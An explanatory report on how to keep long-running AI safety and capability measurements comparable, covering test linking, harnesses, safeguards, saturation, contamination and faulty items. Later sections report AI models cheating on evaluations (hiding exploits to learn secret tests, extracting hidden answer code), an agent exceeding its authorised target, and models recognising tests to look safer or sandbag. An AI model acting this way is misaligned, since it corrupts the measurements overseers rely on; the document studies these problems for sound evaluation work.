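| Alder Mini 1 | 9% | 20% | – |
| Alder Mini 2 | 8% | – | 50% |
| Birch 1 | 10% | 20% | 10% |
| Cedar 1 | 14% | – | 10% |

These results give five different trends.

| What the series follows | Year 1 | Year 2 | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alder 1 | 4% | 4% | Has this model changed since its release? |
| The newest Alder Mini | 9% | 8% | Is Alder's cheap line getting safer? |
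| Alder's strongest release | 4% | 2% | How safe is Alder's best product? |
| The worst model on sale | 10% | 14% | What could an attacker find? |
| All models, weighted by use | 6.2% | 7.2% | How safe is the model behind a typical request? |

The use-weighted rate rises even though both of Alder's product lines improve, because customers moved from Alder 1 to the cheaper and less safe Alder Mini 2. Cedar's arrival adds to the rise, but if Cedar's customers had chosen Alder Mini 2 instead, the rate would still have risen, to 6.6%.

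Weighting each model's results by how much it is used comes closest to measuring casual misuse, but developers rarely publish usage figures. Model family names are an unreliable guide to which model to track, because a developer can give its flagship's name to a smaller, cheaper model. A monitor can avoid relying on names by writing its own rule, such as "the most capable model that any paying customer can use on 1 January".

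The choice of which models to follow also affects real series. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, finds that the highest score on its capability index has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when the first reasoning models appeared. Among non-reasoning models, the highest score rose by 6 points a year. A monitor that had decided in 2023 to follow only the kind of model that was standard then would have missed more than half of the progress.

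### Overlap linking

According to *Treatment of Quality Change*, a chapter of the International Monetary Fund's manual on producer prices, statisticians may compare prices directly only if the items are essentially the same. When a product disappears, they can assume its price would have moved like those of similar products, find a replacement of equal quality, estimate what the difference in quality is worth, or compare the old and new products' prices from a period when both were on sale.

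Suppose a shop sells a laptop for $800 in March and $760 in April. In April it also introduces a better laptop for $950, which costs $912 in May, after the old one has gone. Comparing $912 with $800 would suggest that laptops had become 14% dearer. A statistician instead chains the two changes that compare like with like:

(760 ÷ 800) × (912 ÷ 950) = 0.95 × 0.96 = 0.912

On this measure, the price fell by 8.8%. The calculation treats the $190 gap between the two laptops in April as the value of the better quality.

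Safety monitors can use the same idea when they replace a test. The overlap is a model that was run on both the old test and the new one. The figures in this example are the share of harmful requests that each release refuses.

| | Test A | Test B |
|---|---|---|
| Release 1 | 60% | – |
| Release 2 | 75% | 40% |
| Release 3 | – | 50% |

Release 2's two scores show that test B is much harder than test A, so release 3's 50% on test B is not a decline from release 2's 75% on test A. To estimate how release 3 would have done on test A, the monitor has to assume that some measure of the change from release 2 to release 3 is the same on both tests. The estimate depends heavily on which measure the monitor chooses.

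| What stays the same on both tests | Calculation | Release 3 on test A |
|---|---|---|
| Ratio of refusal rates | 75% × (50 ÷ 40) | 93.75% |
| Difference in percentage points | 75% + 10 points | 85% |
| Ratio of odds | 3 × 1.5 = 4.5, and 4.5 ÷ 5.5 | 81.8% |
| Ratio of failure rates | 100% − 25% × (50 ÷ 60) | 79.2% |

The odds are the number of refusals for each harmful request fulfilled. Release 2 has odds of 75 ÷ 25 = 3 on test A and 40 ÷ 60, or two thirds, on test B. Release 3 has odds of 1 on test B, which is 1.5 times release 2's odds on that test. Multiplying 3 by 1.5 gives release 3 odds of 4.5 on test A, or a refusal rate of 81.8%.

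The assumption affects how safe release 3 appears. At a refusal rate of 93.75%, it would fulfil 6.25% of harmful requests on test A, while at 81.8% it would fulfil 18.2%, almost three times as many. The assumption also affects the apparent pace of improvement. Chaining refusal rates makes the two steps equal, since each release refuses 1.25 times as often as the one before. Chaining odds shows improvement slowing, since the odds of refusal double in the first step and rise by 50% in the second.

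Chaining refusal rates gives a different answer from chaining failure rates, although both describe the same results. It can also produce impossible scores. If release 3 had refused 60% on test B, its chained score on test A would be 112.5%. Chaining odds avoids both problems, which makes it a more sensible assumption, but it may still be wrong.

The monitor can test the assumption by running release 1 on test B as well. Release 1 should refuse 25% of prompts if the ratio of odds is the same on both tests, and 32% if the ratio of refusal rates is the same. Several thousand prompts on each test would be enough to distinguish these results. A result of 45% would contradict both rules and suggest that the tests measure different things, since release 1 would then refuse more often than release 2 on test B but less often on test A. Running several models from different developers on both tests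 would show whether one rule holds across developers or only for one company's models.

Overlap linking can give misleading results even with a good formula. The IMF's *Temporarily and Permanently Missing Prices and Quality Change*, a chapter on consumer prices, notes that firms often price products unusually at the end of their lives, so a price gap in the overlap period may reflect sales strategy as well as quality. Where models turn over rapidly, continually linking in replacements has biased price indices. Refusing to add new products doesn't solve the problem either, because long-run matching would deplete the sample where replacement is rapid, as the IMF warns in its guidance on export and import prices.

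By the time a monitor retires test A, developers may have trained their models on similar prompts. If release 2 would have refused only 65% of test A's prompts without that training, the odds calculation would put release 3 at 73.6% instead of 81.8%. Introducing the new test before the old one becomes unreliable reduces this error.

AI testers can create an overlap between tests years later by running an old model on a new test, if the model still runs. Price collectors can't do this because they can't go back and record a price they missed.

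### Equating tests with common questions

Examination boards write new questions for each sitting because candidates who retake a test might remember the old ones. The new version is rarely exactly as hard as the old one, so scores are adjusted for the difference, which is called *equating*. *An NCME Instructional Module on Traditional Equating Methodology* (Kolen, 1988) describes three ways to collect the data. The same people can take both versions, randomly equivalent groups can take one version each, or different groups can take versions that share some questions.

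The simplest way to compare the difficulty of two versions of a test is to give both to the same test-takers. If a large group averages 72 out of 100 on one version and 77 on the other, the second is five points easier. People get tired or improve with practice, so half of them should take the versions in the opposite order. A model that starts every conversation afresh does neither, and a tester can often run it on both versions within a day.

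Questions shared by the old and new versions of a test are useful when the old models no longer run. In Kolen's example, group A averages 72 on version 1 and group B averages 77 on version 2. Either group B is better or version 2 is easier. The two versions share 20 questions, on which group A gets 65% and group B gets 75%. Group B leads by 10 points on the shared questions but only 5 on the whole test, so version 2 seems to be about 5 points harder. Kolen warns that this is a considerable simplification and that a full equating method might reverse the conclusion.

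The prompts shared by the old and new tests have to resemble the whole test. Suppose model A resists 70% of jailbreaks and refuses 80% of plain harmful requests, while model B resists 80% of jailbreaks and refuses 70% of plain harmful requests. On a test with equal numbers of each, both score 75%. If jailbreaks make up three quarters of the shared prompts, model A scores 72.5% on them and model B 77.5%. A tester relying on those prompts would conclude that B was safer. Kolen uses the same percentages for two groups of examinees.

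The common prompts must also stay secret. If they leak and developers train models to refuse them, new models will score higher on those prompts without being safer in general. The tester would then overestimate both the models' progress and the difficulty of the new version of the test.

Equating can correct for differences in difficulty between tests, but not for differences in content. The handbook *Educational Measurement* (2026) uses "equating" for alternate forms of one test and "linking" for distinct tests. Two versions of a jailbreak test with different prompts of the same kinds might be equated, but a jailbreak test and an honesty test can't be, even if both are scored from 0 to 100.

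Errors accumulate over a long chain of links. If each link adds an independent standard error of 2 points, a chain of nine links has a standard error of 6. Kolen suggests "double links", which connect a new version with two older ones through separate sets of common questions. If the two links give clearly different results, at least one of them is wrong.

### One scale for many benchmarks

*Item response theory* replaces the separate links with one statistical model. Each test-taker has an ability, each question has a difficulty, and the chance of a correct answer depends on the gap between them. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, apply the same idea to whole benchmarks. They use this formula:

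score = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−α(*C* − *D*)))

*C* is the AI model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is the benchmark's slope. exp(*x*) means *e* (about 2.718) raised to the power *x*. When capability equals difficulty, the expected score is 50%.

The slope determines how fast scores rise as models improve. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two benchmarks with the same difficulty, 145.4 on its scale.

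| | WeirdML (slope 0.08) | ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) |
|---|---|---|
| Expected score at capability 140 | 39% | 25% |
| Expected score at capability 150 | 59% | 72% |
| Capability gain needed to go from 20% to 80% | About 35 points | About 13 points |

ARC-AGI separates models with capabilities near 145 better than WeirdML does, but it saturates sooner. If capability grew at a constant rate, someone tracking only ARC-AGI would still see scores jump suddenly, while WeirdML scores would rise steadily.

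Under the formula, the logarithm of a model's odds is α(*C* − *D*), so chaining odds works only if the two tests have the same slope, α. Otherwise, the same gain in capability multiplies the odds by a different factor on each test. In the refusal example, if test B had half the slope of test A, release 3's score on test A would be 87.1% instead of 81.8%. Estimating the difference in slope takes at least two shared models, and checking whether the formula fits takes a third.

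Ho and colleagues used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. Some scores came from Epoch AI's own tests, which use consistent settings, and others came from outside sources, whose settings often vary. The researchers left out models with scores on three or fewer benchmarks because these provide little overlap. They then used least squares to fit capabilities, difficulties and slopes to the scores. Google DeepMind funded the work, and two of the five authors work there.

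This kind of fit has no natural zero or unit, because adding the same number to every capability and difficulty leaves the predicted scores unchanged. The researchers therefore set the difficulty of one benchmark, WinoGrande, to 0 and its slope to 1. On this scale, GPT-4 scores 1.60 and GPT-5 scores 2.65.

The method fits well where data are plentiful, explaining on average 71% of the variation for benchmarks with more than 25 scores and 81% for those with more than 40. It is less reliable for the newest and hardest benchmarks, on which most models score near zero, and the researchers think it probably overestimates their difficulty. The results also depend on how people group questions into benchmarks. Splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would roughly double its weight without changing the questions.

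A long series lets analysts look for changes in the pace of progress. Ho and colleagues found that the best models' capability grew by 0.35 units a year before April 2024 and 0.69 afterwards. In simulations, their method usually detected a doubling of pace within two or three months when the data were moderately noisy. But it also raised false alarms in an average of 38% of simulations with no acceleration, so an alarm justifies investigation but doesn't prove that progress has sped up.

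The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) applies the formula to data that Epoch AI updates regularly. It covers 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*. The index now uses a Bayesian method, which yields a range of plausible values for each model. It includes a model only if at least four of the model's adjusted scores are between 10% and 90%, because scores near either end of the scale provide little information about capability.

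Epoch AI fixes Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so these two models have no uncertainty on the scale. The uncertainty range for any other model describes its position relative to them. Epoch AI gives OpenAI's o1, for example, a score of 142.7 with a 90% range of 140.9 to 143.7.

Old scores can change even when nobody retests the old models. Epoch AI's *FAQ* explains that every update fits all models and benchmarks together, and that Epoch AI may also revisit the two reference points. In an invented example, the fit gives Claude 3.5 Sonnet 1.0, GPT-5 2.0 and a third model 2.5 before conversion to the published scale, where the third model scores 160. If new results raise GPT-5 to 2.1 and leave the others unchanged, GPT-5 stays at 150 on the published scale because it is a reference point, but the third model falls from 160 to about 157.

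These revisions use new evidence, so they usually improve the estimates, but comparing scores from different editions can mislead. Suppose one model scores 146 in January's edition and its successor scores 149 in June's, but the June edition also raises the older model's score to 147.5. The successor's gain is 1.5 points, but someone comparing the two original announcements would report 3.

Two indices can use the same formula and still not be comparable. According to *Epoch AI*, a third-party profile, Anthropic built an internal version of the ECI with about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them its own. Its scores aren't directly comparable with public ECI scores because few results connect the internal benchmarks with the public ones.

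### Whether safety fits on one scale

The results from Ho and colleagues concern capability, which one number summarizes fairly well, perhaps because better training tends to improve many skills at once. But Claude models did better than predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on a multimodal one. The researchers also cite an analysis of similar data that found a second dimension, strong coding combined with weak vision and mathematics, which its author called "Claudiness".

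Safety behaviour is less likely to fit one dimension. A developer can train a model to refuse biology requests without making it more honest, and Concordia AI found that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control was stagnating. However, GPT-6.2 Astra did better than Gemini 4 Neon on both Gray Swan's chemical-weapons test and its cheating test. That would fit a common dimension, but two models are far too few to establish one, and the result may instead reflect a careful developer working on each problem separately.

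Measuring different behaviours on one scale can create a false trend. Suppose one model scores 90 for resisting jailbreaks and 50 for honesty, while another scores 50 and 90. If the two tests have equal difficulty and slope, a one-dimensional fit rates the models equally. If the monitor later drops the honesty test, the first model will seem to have become much safer than the second, although neither has changed.

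The formula also assumes that a benchmark is equally difficult for every model. That is reasonable for a mathematics problem that stays out of training data. But known jailbreaks are easier to resist for models whose developers have studied them, so a high score might reflect familiarity with one list of attacks.

Researchers could test whether a single safety scale works by fitting the formula to some of the results and using it to predict the rest. If a model's scores on refusal and jailbreak tests predict its honesty score no better than the average honesty score of all models does, honesty needs its own scale. Until a single scale is shown to predict well, monitors should keep separate series for resistance to misuse, honesty and the conduct of agents.

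Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* describes separate scores for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity. These scores show whether a model is unusually strong in one domain. They cannot show whether cyber skills are advancing faster than general capability over the long term, because Epoch AI scales them all to rise at the same overall pace as the general index. If safety researchers scaled honesty and jailbreak resistance scores this way, they would hide the split that Concordia AI found.

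### One model under two harnesses

A series can also break when the model and the test stay the same. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar, game-like environments in which a model must work out the rules without instructions. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports best scores of 62.7% and 99.9% for the same model, and the difference comes mainly from the harness.

In the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it saves. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations, using features OpenAI designed for its models. ARC Prize ran both harnesses at six levels of reasoning effort.

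| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Xhigh | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

GPT-6 Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3 varies with reasoning effort by up to 45 points under the Standard harness, but by only about 3 points under the Provider Adapter harness. The model scores higher with no reasoning effort under the Provider Adapter than with maximum effort under the Standard harness. A label such as "GPT-6 Astra, ARC-AGI-3" omits the harness and reasoning effort, which together largely determine the score.

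Comparing releases under different harnesses can exaggerate progress. *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, an article on the technology news site TNW, describes a widely shared comparison, repeated in TNW's own coverage, between Astra's 99.9% and the 7.8% scored by OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. The 7.8% came from the Standard harness, and with both models on that harness, the gain is 55 points instead of 92. Five weeks before Astra's release, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had described how much GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose when the harness retained the model's reasoning and condensed long conversations.

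The Standard harness is fairer for comparing developers, while the Provider Adapter result is closer to what a customer could get from OpenAI's model with its own tools. For tests of dangerous skills, it is more cautious to act on the higher result, since an attacker will also use whatever features help. ARC Prize has promised to report both results, and its *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* labels the two conditions. A monitor could keep the two series separate and estimate the gap from models tested under both. It shouldn't subtract a fixed correction, because Astra's gap ranges from 36 points at maximum effort to more than 80 at low effort.

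### Safeguards outside the model

Developers increasingly sell a model together with filters that inspect requests or answers. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 costs twice as much* describes filters for cybersecurity, biology, chemistry and attempts to copy the model. When a filter flags a request, the system sends it to another model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic put the share of affected sessions at less than 5%, while the testing company Artificial Analysis measured rerouting in about 8% of tasks. Artificial Analysis's score for Fable 5 therefore combines answers from two models.

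The mixture matters more in a safety test, where most requests are the kind that filters are meant to catch. Suppose a filter catches 80% of harmful requests and passes them to a second model, which fulfils 10% of them. The main model handles the remaining 20% and fulfils 30% of those. The whole system fulfils 8% + 6% = 14% of harmful requests. If the company loosens the filter so that it catches only half, the figure rises to 20%, although neither model has changed.

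A monitor therefore needs to decide whether it is measuring the model or the product. thezvi notes in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* that these two Claude products use the same model, but Mythos has more permissive safeguards, mainly in biology and cybersecurity. A series on the model's honesty might need only one entry for both, but a series on help with cyberattacks needs two because the products can give customers different answers.

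Comparisons between releases also need to separate the model from its safeguards. After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI built a test of whether a model given a difficult or impossible task goes beyond its authorised target. GPT-5.6 Sol, run without its production safeguards, did so in 48% of cases, and GPT-6 Astra did so in 0%. Running the new test on the older release was good practice because it allows the two to be compared on the same test. But if Astra ran with production safeguards, some of the fall could come from them rather than from the model. Testing both releases with and without safeguards would separate the two effects.

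### Changes under one model name

Customers often access a model through a name that stays the same when the developer updates the model. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4. Accuracy at telling prime numbers from composite ones fell from 84% to 51%, and the share of sensitive questions that the model answered directly fell from 21% to 5%. A series labelled only "GPT-4" would have shown a large change in safety behaviour with no new release to explain it.

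The study also shows how easily a test can misrepresent such a change. The first version of the test included only prime numbers. Narayanan and Kapoor pointed out in *Is GPT-4 Getting Worse over Time?* (2023) that a model that switched from usually answering "prime" to usually answering "composite" would appear to get much worse on such a test, even if it could never tell the two apart. Chen and colleagues later added composite numbers. The June version's 51% is about what a model would score by always giving the same answer.

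Testers still have to check which version of a model they have. thezvi reports that METR tested an early version of Anthropic's Model 3 that was stronger at AI research than the released model. Mythos 5.2 is also a variant of Model 3. METR's results are valuable evidence about what Anthropic had in-house, but recording them as results for Mythos 5.2 would attribute them to the wrong version.

Dated version names help when developers offer them, although they may not cover changes to filters or hidden instructions. Regular retesting can detect some of these changes. Suppose a monitor sends the same 1,000 prompts to a service every week and the usual failure rate is 5%. The difference between two weeks' rates would have a standard error of no more than about 1 percentage point from random variation. If the monitor investigated every difference of at least two standard errors, it would have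 two or three false alarms in a typical year. A threshold of three standard errors would nearly eliminate false alarms, but the monitor could then miss changes smaller than 3 points. After a suspicious result, repeating the test with new prompts helps distinguish a general change from a patch for the monitor's own prompts.

### Rules for a series that lasts

Retired models should stay runnable so that a monitor can run new tests on them, since stored answers only allow old tests to be rescored under a new rule. Developers of closed models would have to keep copies and give the monitor access, perhaps through an auditor, after they stop selling them. Old models with dangerous capabilities would need the same protection against theft as current ones.

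A monitor should also choose a few *anchor models* and retest the exact same versions in every edition. The anchors should come from several developers and range from weak to strong, because a difference in slope between two tests cannot be detected from models with similar scores. If all the anchors suddenly do worse on the same test, the cause is more likely to be the harness or the scoring than the models. Retesting also measures reliability directly, which comparing new releases cannot do.

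Every change that could affect the readings needs a break in the chart, marked with the date and a short description. This includes changes to the sample, prompts, scoring, harness, reasoning effort and outside safeguards. Concordia AI's version 2.0, METR's revisions of its time horizons and the AI Safety Index's changes of indicators all need such breaks. If a monitor links the readings before and after a break, it should state the formula and the models tested in both periods, and keep the original readings available so that others can try a different link.

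When a method changes, the monitor should run the old and new versions together for at least two editions. Suppose a risk index rises from 10 to 12 under the old method and from 16 to 24 under the new one. With only the first edition to compare, the monitor would see that the new method gives higher numbers, but not that it also gives a faster rise, 50% instead of 20%. Multiplying the old series by 1.6 to join it to the new one would hide this difference in trend.

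## When a score stops meaning what it did

A score's meaning can change even when the questions, harness and scoring rule stay the same for years. Models can become too capable for the test, see its questions in training, exploit its scoring or detect that they are being tested. Some questions are also faulty from the start, which matters most once models can answer nearly all the others. METR's time horizon, a widely cited measure of AI progress, has had several of these problems.

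### How the time horizon works

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (METR, 2025) introduced the *50% time horizon*, the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person needs, at which a model is expected to succeed half the time. The horizon describes how hard a task the model can do, not how long the model takes, so a model may finish a two-hour task in minutes. In a 2026 note for METR, one of the paper's main authors corrects the common belief that the horizon is how long an AI can work on its own, and adds that many people overstate its precision.

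To get the human times, METR pays professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt the tasks, and averages the times of those who succeed. Where it has no reliable times, it uses estimates. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that each model then makes six attempts at each task. As Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* describes, the last step is a logistic regression on the logarithm of the human time, which can be written as:

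chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (*t*/*h*)^β)

Here *t* is the time a person needs, *h* is the horizon, and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. For an invented model with a two-hour horizon and a β of 0.8, the curve gives these values:

| Time a person needs | Chance that the model succeeds |
|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 84% |
| 30 minutes | 75% |
| 1 hour | 64% |
| 2 hours | 50% |
| 4 hours | 36% |
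| 8 hours | 25% |

Results vary a lot between tasks of similar length, which the smooth curve doesn't show. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes in METR's original series. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest. Its horizon therefore depends on which tasks METR included.

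In January 2026, METR moved to version 1.1 of its suite, which has 228 tasks. METR (2026) re-estimated the horizons of 14 of the 33 models in the old series and found that the new values generally lay within the old margins of error. But those margins are wide, and GPT-5's horizon rose 56%, from 137 minutes to 214, with no change to the model.

In March, METR corrected a mistake in its *regularisation*, a penalty that stops a fitted curve from following chance variation too closely. According to METR (2026), the correction cut recent models' horizons by up to 20% and earlier models' by less. An uneven correction also changes the trend. For example, if the best horizon rises from 50 to 400 minutes in 270 days, it doubles every 90 days. Taking 5% off the first figure and 20% off the last increases the doubling time to 98 days.

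### Saturation

METR needs tasks both shorter and longer than a model's time horizon, the task length at which its success rate falls to 50%, to estimate that horizon. Once a model completes most of the longest tasks, its horizon lies beyond the data and has to be extrapolated. In its February progress report, METR (2026) called its current task suite nearly saturated, weeks after introducing the suite. On May 8, 2026, METR added a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with these tasks.

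The formula shows why precision disappears. With a β of 0.8, a model with a 40-hour horizon would complete 68% of 16-hour tasks, and one with a 60-hour horizon would complete 74%. If the suite had 31 such tasks and each counted as one independent result, the standard error would be about 8 percentage points. That is larger than the 6-point gap between the models, so the test could not distinguish them even though one has a 50% longer horizon.

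Signs of saturation include scores that bunch near the maximum and margins of error that extend much further up than down. A plateau below the maximum may have another cause, such as a limit on how much computing power the model can use. AISI found that raising this limit changes both the measured capability of AI agents and the apparent speed of progress. Before accepting a result, METR therefore checks whether the model had enough computing power to finish.

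The usual fix is to add harder tasks, but when harder tasks are longer, measuring how long people need for them takes many hours of expert work. Version 1.1 has 31 tasks that take people eight hours or more, and METR has measured human times for only five. If three experts each spent 16 hours on every one of the 31 tasks, the total would be 1,488 hours. Estimating the times takes less work, but errors in the estimates affect the result. If METR overestimated the length of all its long tasks by 50%, the time horizons of the strongest models would also be about 50% too long.

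A safety test can look saturated before it is. A rise in refusals from 99% to 99.9% looks tiny on a chart, but it cuts failures to a tenth. Anyone tracking the scores can plot the failure rate instead and add prompts until there are enough failures to compare models. If every model still almost never fails, the test needs stronger attacks.

### Exposure in training data

A model that has met a test's questions in training can score points from memory. If a share *e* of the questions is memorised and the model would answer a share *a* of the others correctly, then:

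score = *e* + (1 − *e*) × *a*

A model that can really solve 60% of problems scores 64% if it has memorised a tenth of them and 76% if it has memorised four tenths. A series of scores could therefore rise by 12 points with no gain in ability.

SWE-bench Verified was a standard test of coding until early 2026. It gives a model a real bug report from open-source software and runs tests on the model's fix. The bug reports and the human programmers' fixes are public, so models could be trained on them from the start. In an audit published in February 2026, OpenAI found that frontier models had seen some of the problems in training, and concluded that the benchmark had lost its value as a measure of coding ability (The Decoder, *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*).

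One sign that a model saw a test's problems in training is that it reproduces details of the official answer that nobody could infer from the question. Another is a much better score on old problems than on new ones of the same kind. The new problems may be harder, so a tester needs to compare the result with that of an older model trained before either set was public. Suppose the older model scores 50% on the old problems and 45% on the new ones, while a recent model scores 76% and 60%. The gap has grown from 5 points to 16, and exposure to the old problems probably explains much of the 11-point increase.

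Secret or newly written questions prevent the problem, at least for a while. Once a question leaks, the tester has to replace it, because no method reliably removes it from a model trained on it.

### Faulty items

OpenAI's audit also examined 138 of the 500 problems, chosen because models often failed them, and found that at least 59.4% had flawed tests that reject correct solutions. That is about 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark. A model that solved every problem but was marked wrong on those 82 would score 83.6%, so developers competing for the last few points were partly measuring how well their models coped with bad tests.

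Faulty items and exposure distort scores more when they occur together. When a test accepts only one of several correct solutions, a model that has seen the original fix is more likely to produce the accepted one. The more faulty items a benchmark contains, the more its top scores reflect memorization.

OpenAI designed the audit to find tests that are too strict. Tests that are too lax pass code that doesn't work, so they would mostly be among the problems that models solve, which OpenAI did not select for the audit. Correcting only the strict tests can push every score up. To get an unbiased result, an auditor should also check a random sample of the solutions that passed.

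Pass rates can help testers find faulty items. If 60% of weak models pass an item but only 30% of strong ones do, it probably has a wrong answer key or an ambiguous instruction. After correcting or removing the item, the tester should rescore old models on the revised set, or the correction will look like progress. METR changed or removed faulty tasks when it moved to version 1.1, which is one reason to compare models only within a version. In September 2026, Epoch AI rated the whole SWE-bench Verified benchmark "Flawed".

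### Optimisation against the test

A score loses meaning when people or models raise it without improving the skill it is meant to measure, which can happen without the developer intending it. In METR's original suite, only 14 tasks fell between one and four hours, the range that mattered most for the best models of 2025, and their topics were public. A developer that trained a model on similar tasks for commercial reasons might gain two extra successes out of 14, raising the success rate by 14 percentage points in the part of the curve that determines the horizon.

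Models can also raise their scores by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids, both of which METR counts as cheating. METR (2026) found more cheating in OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same basic agent software. In one task, the model hid an exploit in its intermediate submissions to learn about the secret tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

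The time horizon then depended almost entirely on how METR scored these attempts.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | More than 270 hours | Beyond the suite's reliable range |

The highest reading is at least 24 times the lowest, or more than four and a half doublings. At the 89-day doubling time METR calculated in January for the period since 2024, that would be over 13 months of progress.

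A model's success rate can depend heavily on how the tester counts cheating. Suppose a model attempts ten long tasks, solves three honestly, fails three and cheats on four. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure, 70% if it counts as success and 50% if the tester drops those tasks. The 30% is too low if the model could have solved some of the four honestly, and the 50% is too high if it cheats mainly on tasks it can't solve. The tester can't tell which figure is right without knowing how many of the four the model would have solved if cheating had been impossible.

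METR considered none of its three results a robust measurement. It still judged that the model was not far beyond the state of the art, based on the long-term trend and other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared. That judgement is sensible, but it loses much of the value of an independent test because it relies on the developer's figures and the trend that a new measurement is supposed to check. OpenAI's communications and legal staff also had to approve METR's post, though METR reports that their review did not change its conclusions.

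Cheating also occurs outside METR's tasks. In July 2026, AISI announced that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. Testers look for it by reading records of what the model did. METR flags suspicious runs with language models, keyword searches and manual checks, and several people then review them. The best fix is to close the loophole and run the task again, which shows whether the model can solve it without cheating. Until then, a monitor should publish the result under each scoring rule alongside the cheating rate. The cheating rate is also a useful safety indicator, but METR warns that the wording of the instructions can affect it, so the prompt should stay the same over time, as with any other series.

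### Safety scores that track capability

A developer can also raise some safety scores without doing any safety work, by training a more capable model. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) tested how common this is. They gathered dozens of models' scores on standard capability benchmarks and used principal component analysis to find the weighted combination that best captured the differences between models. They used this combination as a general capability score and measured how strongly it correlated, across models, with scores on each safety benchmark.

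The single component explained roughly three quarters of the variation in capability. Scores on some safety benchmarks correlated strongly with it, at around 0.8 for ETHICS, a test of moral judgement, and TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods. Scores on bias tests correlated much more weakly. Safety scores on tests of hazardous knowledge fell as capability rose, because more capable models know more that could be misused. The researchers used the term *safetywashing* for presenting gains in capability as progress in safety.

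Two measures of the same property can differ in how closely they track capability. A model is well *calibrated* if its confidence matches how often it is right. The Brier score averages the squared gaps between confidence and outcome, so lower is better. A model that assigns 60% confidence to every answer and is right 60% of the time scores 0.24, while one that assigns 90% and is right 90% of the time scores 0.09. Both are perfectly calibrated, so the whole improvement comes from answering more questions correctly. Ren and colleagues found that Brier scores tracked capability much more closely than a measure of calibration error alone did.

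These correlations describe models from 2024 and earlier. Concordia AI found that reasoning models were more capable than others but about equally safe, which suggests that the pattern does not hold for every safety measure. A monitor can easily repeat the check for each new edition, using a general capability measure such as the Epoch Capabilities Index.

An indicator can report how far each model is above or below the safety score expected at its capability. Suppose the safety scores of past models fit the line 40 + 0.5*C*, where *C* is capability out of 100. A model with a capability of 60 has an expected safety score of 70 and actually scores 72. Its successor, with a capability of 80, has an expected score of 80 but scores 78. The raw safety score has risen by 6 points, but the developer has gone from 2 points above the line to 2 below it.

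A safety measure that is correlated with capability can still matter. A patient who asks a chatbot about drug doses benefits from fewer false answers, whether the improvement comes from safety research or a bigger model. The raw score is the right one for judging how dangerous a product is, while the score adjusted for capability is better for judging whether a developer's safety work achieved more than ordinary progress would have. A correlation found across past models may not hold for new ones, so a monitor should not drop a safety test just because capability has predicted its results so far.

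### Models that recognise a test

O'Brien's *Evaluation Awareness* uses that term for a model's ability to detect that it is being tested. Such a model may make itself look safer than it is, either by deliberately doing worse in a test of dangerous skills or by behaving better than usual in a test of its conduct.

In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, published *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*. It reports that the rate at which a model's written reasoning referred to being evaluated rose from 2% to 20.6% during an experimental training run. After the researchers trained OpenAI's o3 to reason about rules against covert action, the share of tests in which it acted covertly fell from 13% to 0.4%. But the paper also presents evidence that awareness of being tested reduces covert action, so some of that fall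 may not carry over to real use.

A simple calculation shows how large the distortion can be. If a model recognises a share *r* of tests, then:

measured rate = *r* × rate when it recognises the test + (1 − *r*) × rate when it does not

Suppose four successive releases misbehave in 1% of the tests they recognise, and never mistake real use for a test.

| Release | Tests recognised | Misbehaviour when unaware | Measured misbehaviour |
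|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 10% | 9.8% |
| 2 | 20.6% | 10% | 8.1% |
| 3 | 60% | 10% | 4.6% |
| 4 | 60% | 12% | 5.4% |

Measured misbehaviour falls by more than half between the first release and the third, although users would see no change. The fourth release behaves worse than the first in real use but scores much better on the test.

Leaving out the runs in which the model's reasoning mentions a test corrects the score only if the model mentions every test it recognises. If release 3 mentions only half of the tests it recognises, the remaining runs have a misbehaviour rate of 6.1%, well below the true 10%. Experiments that make a model more or less aware that it is being tested are better evidence, because they show how much its behaviour depends on that awareness.

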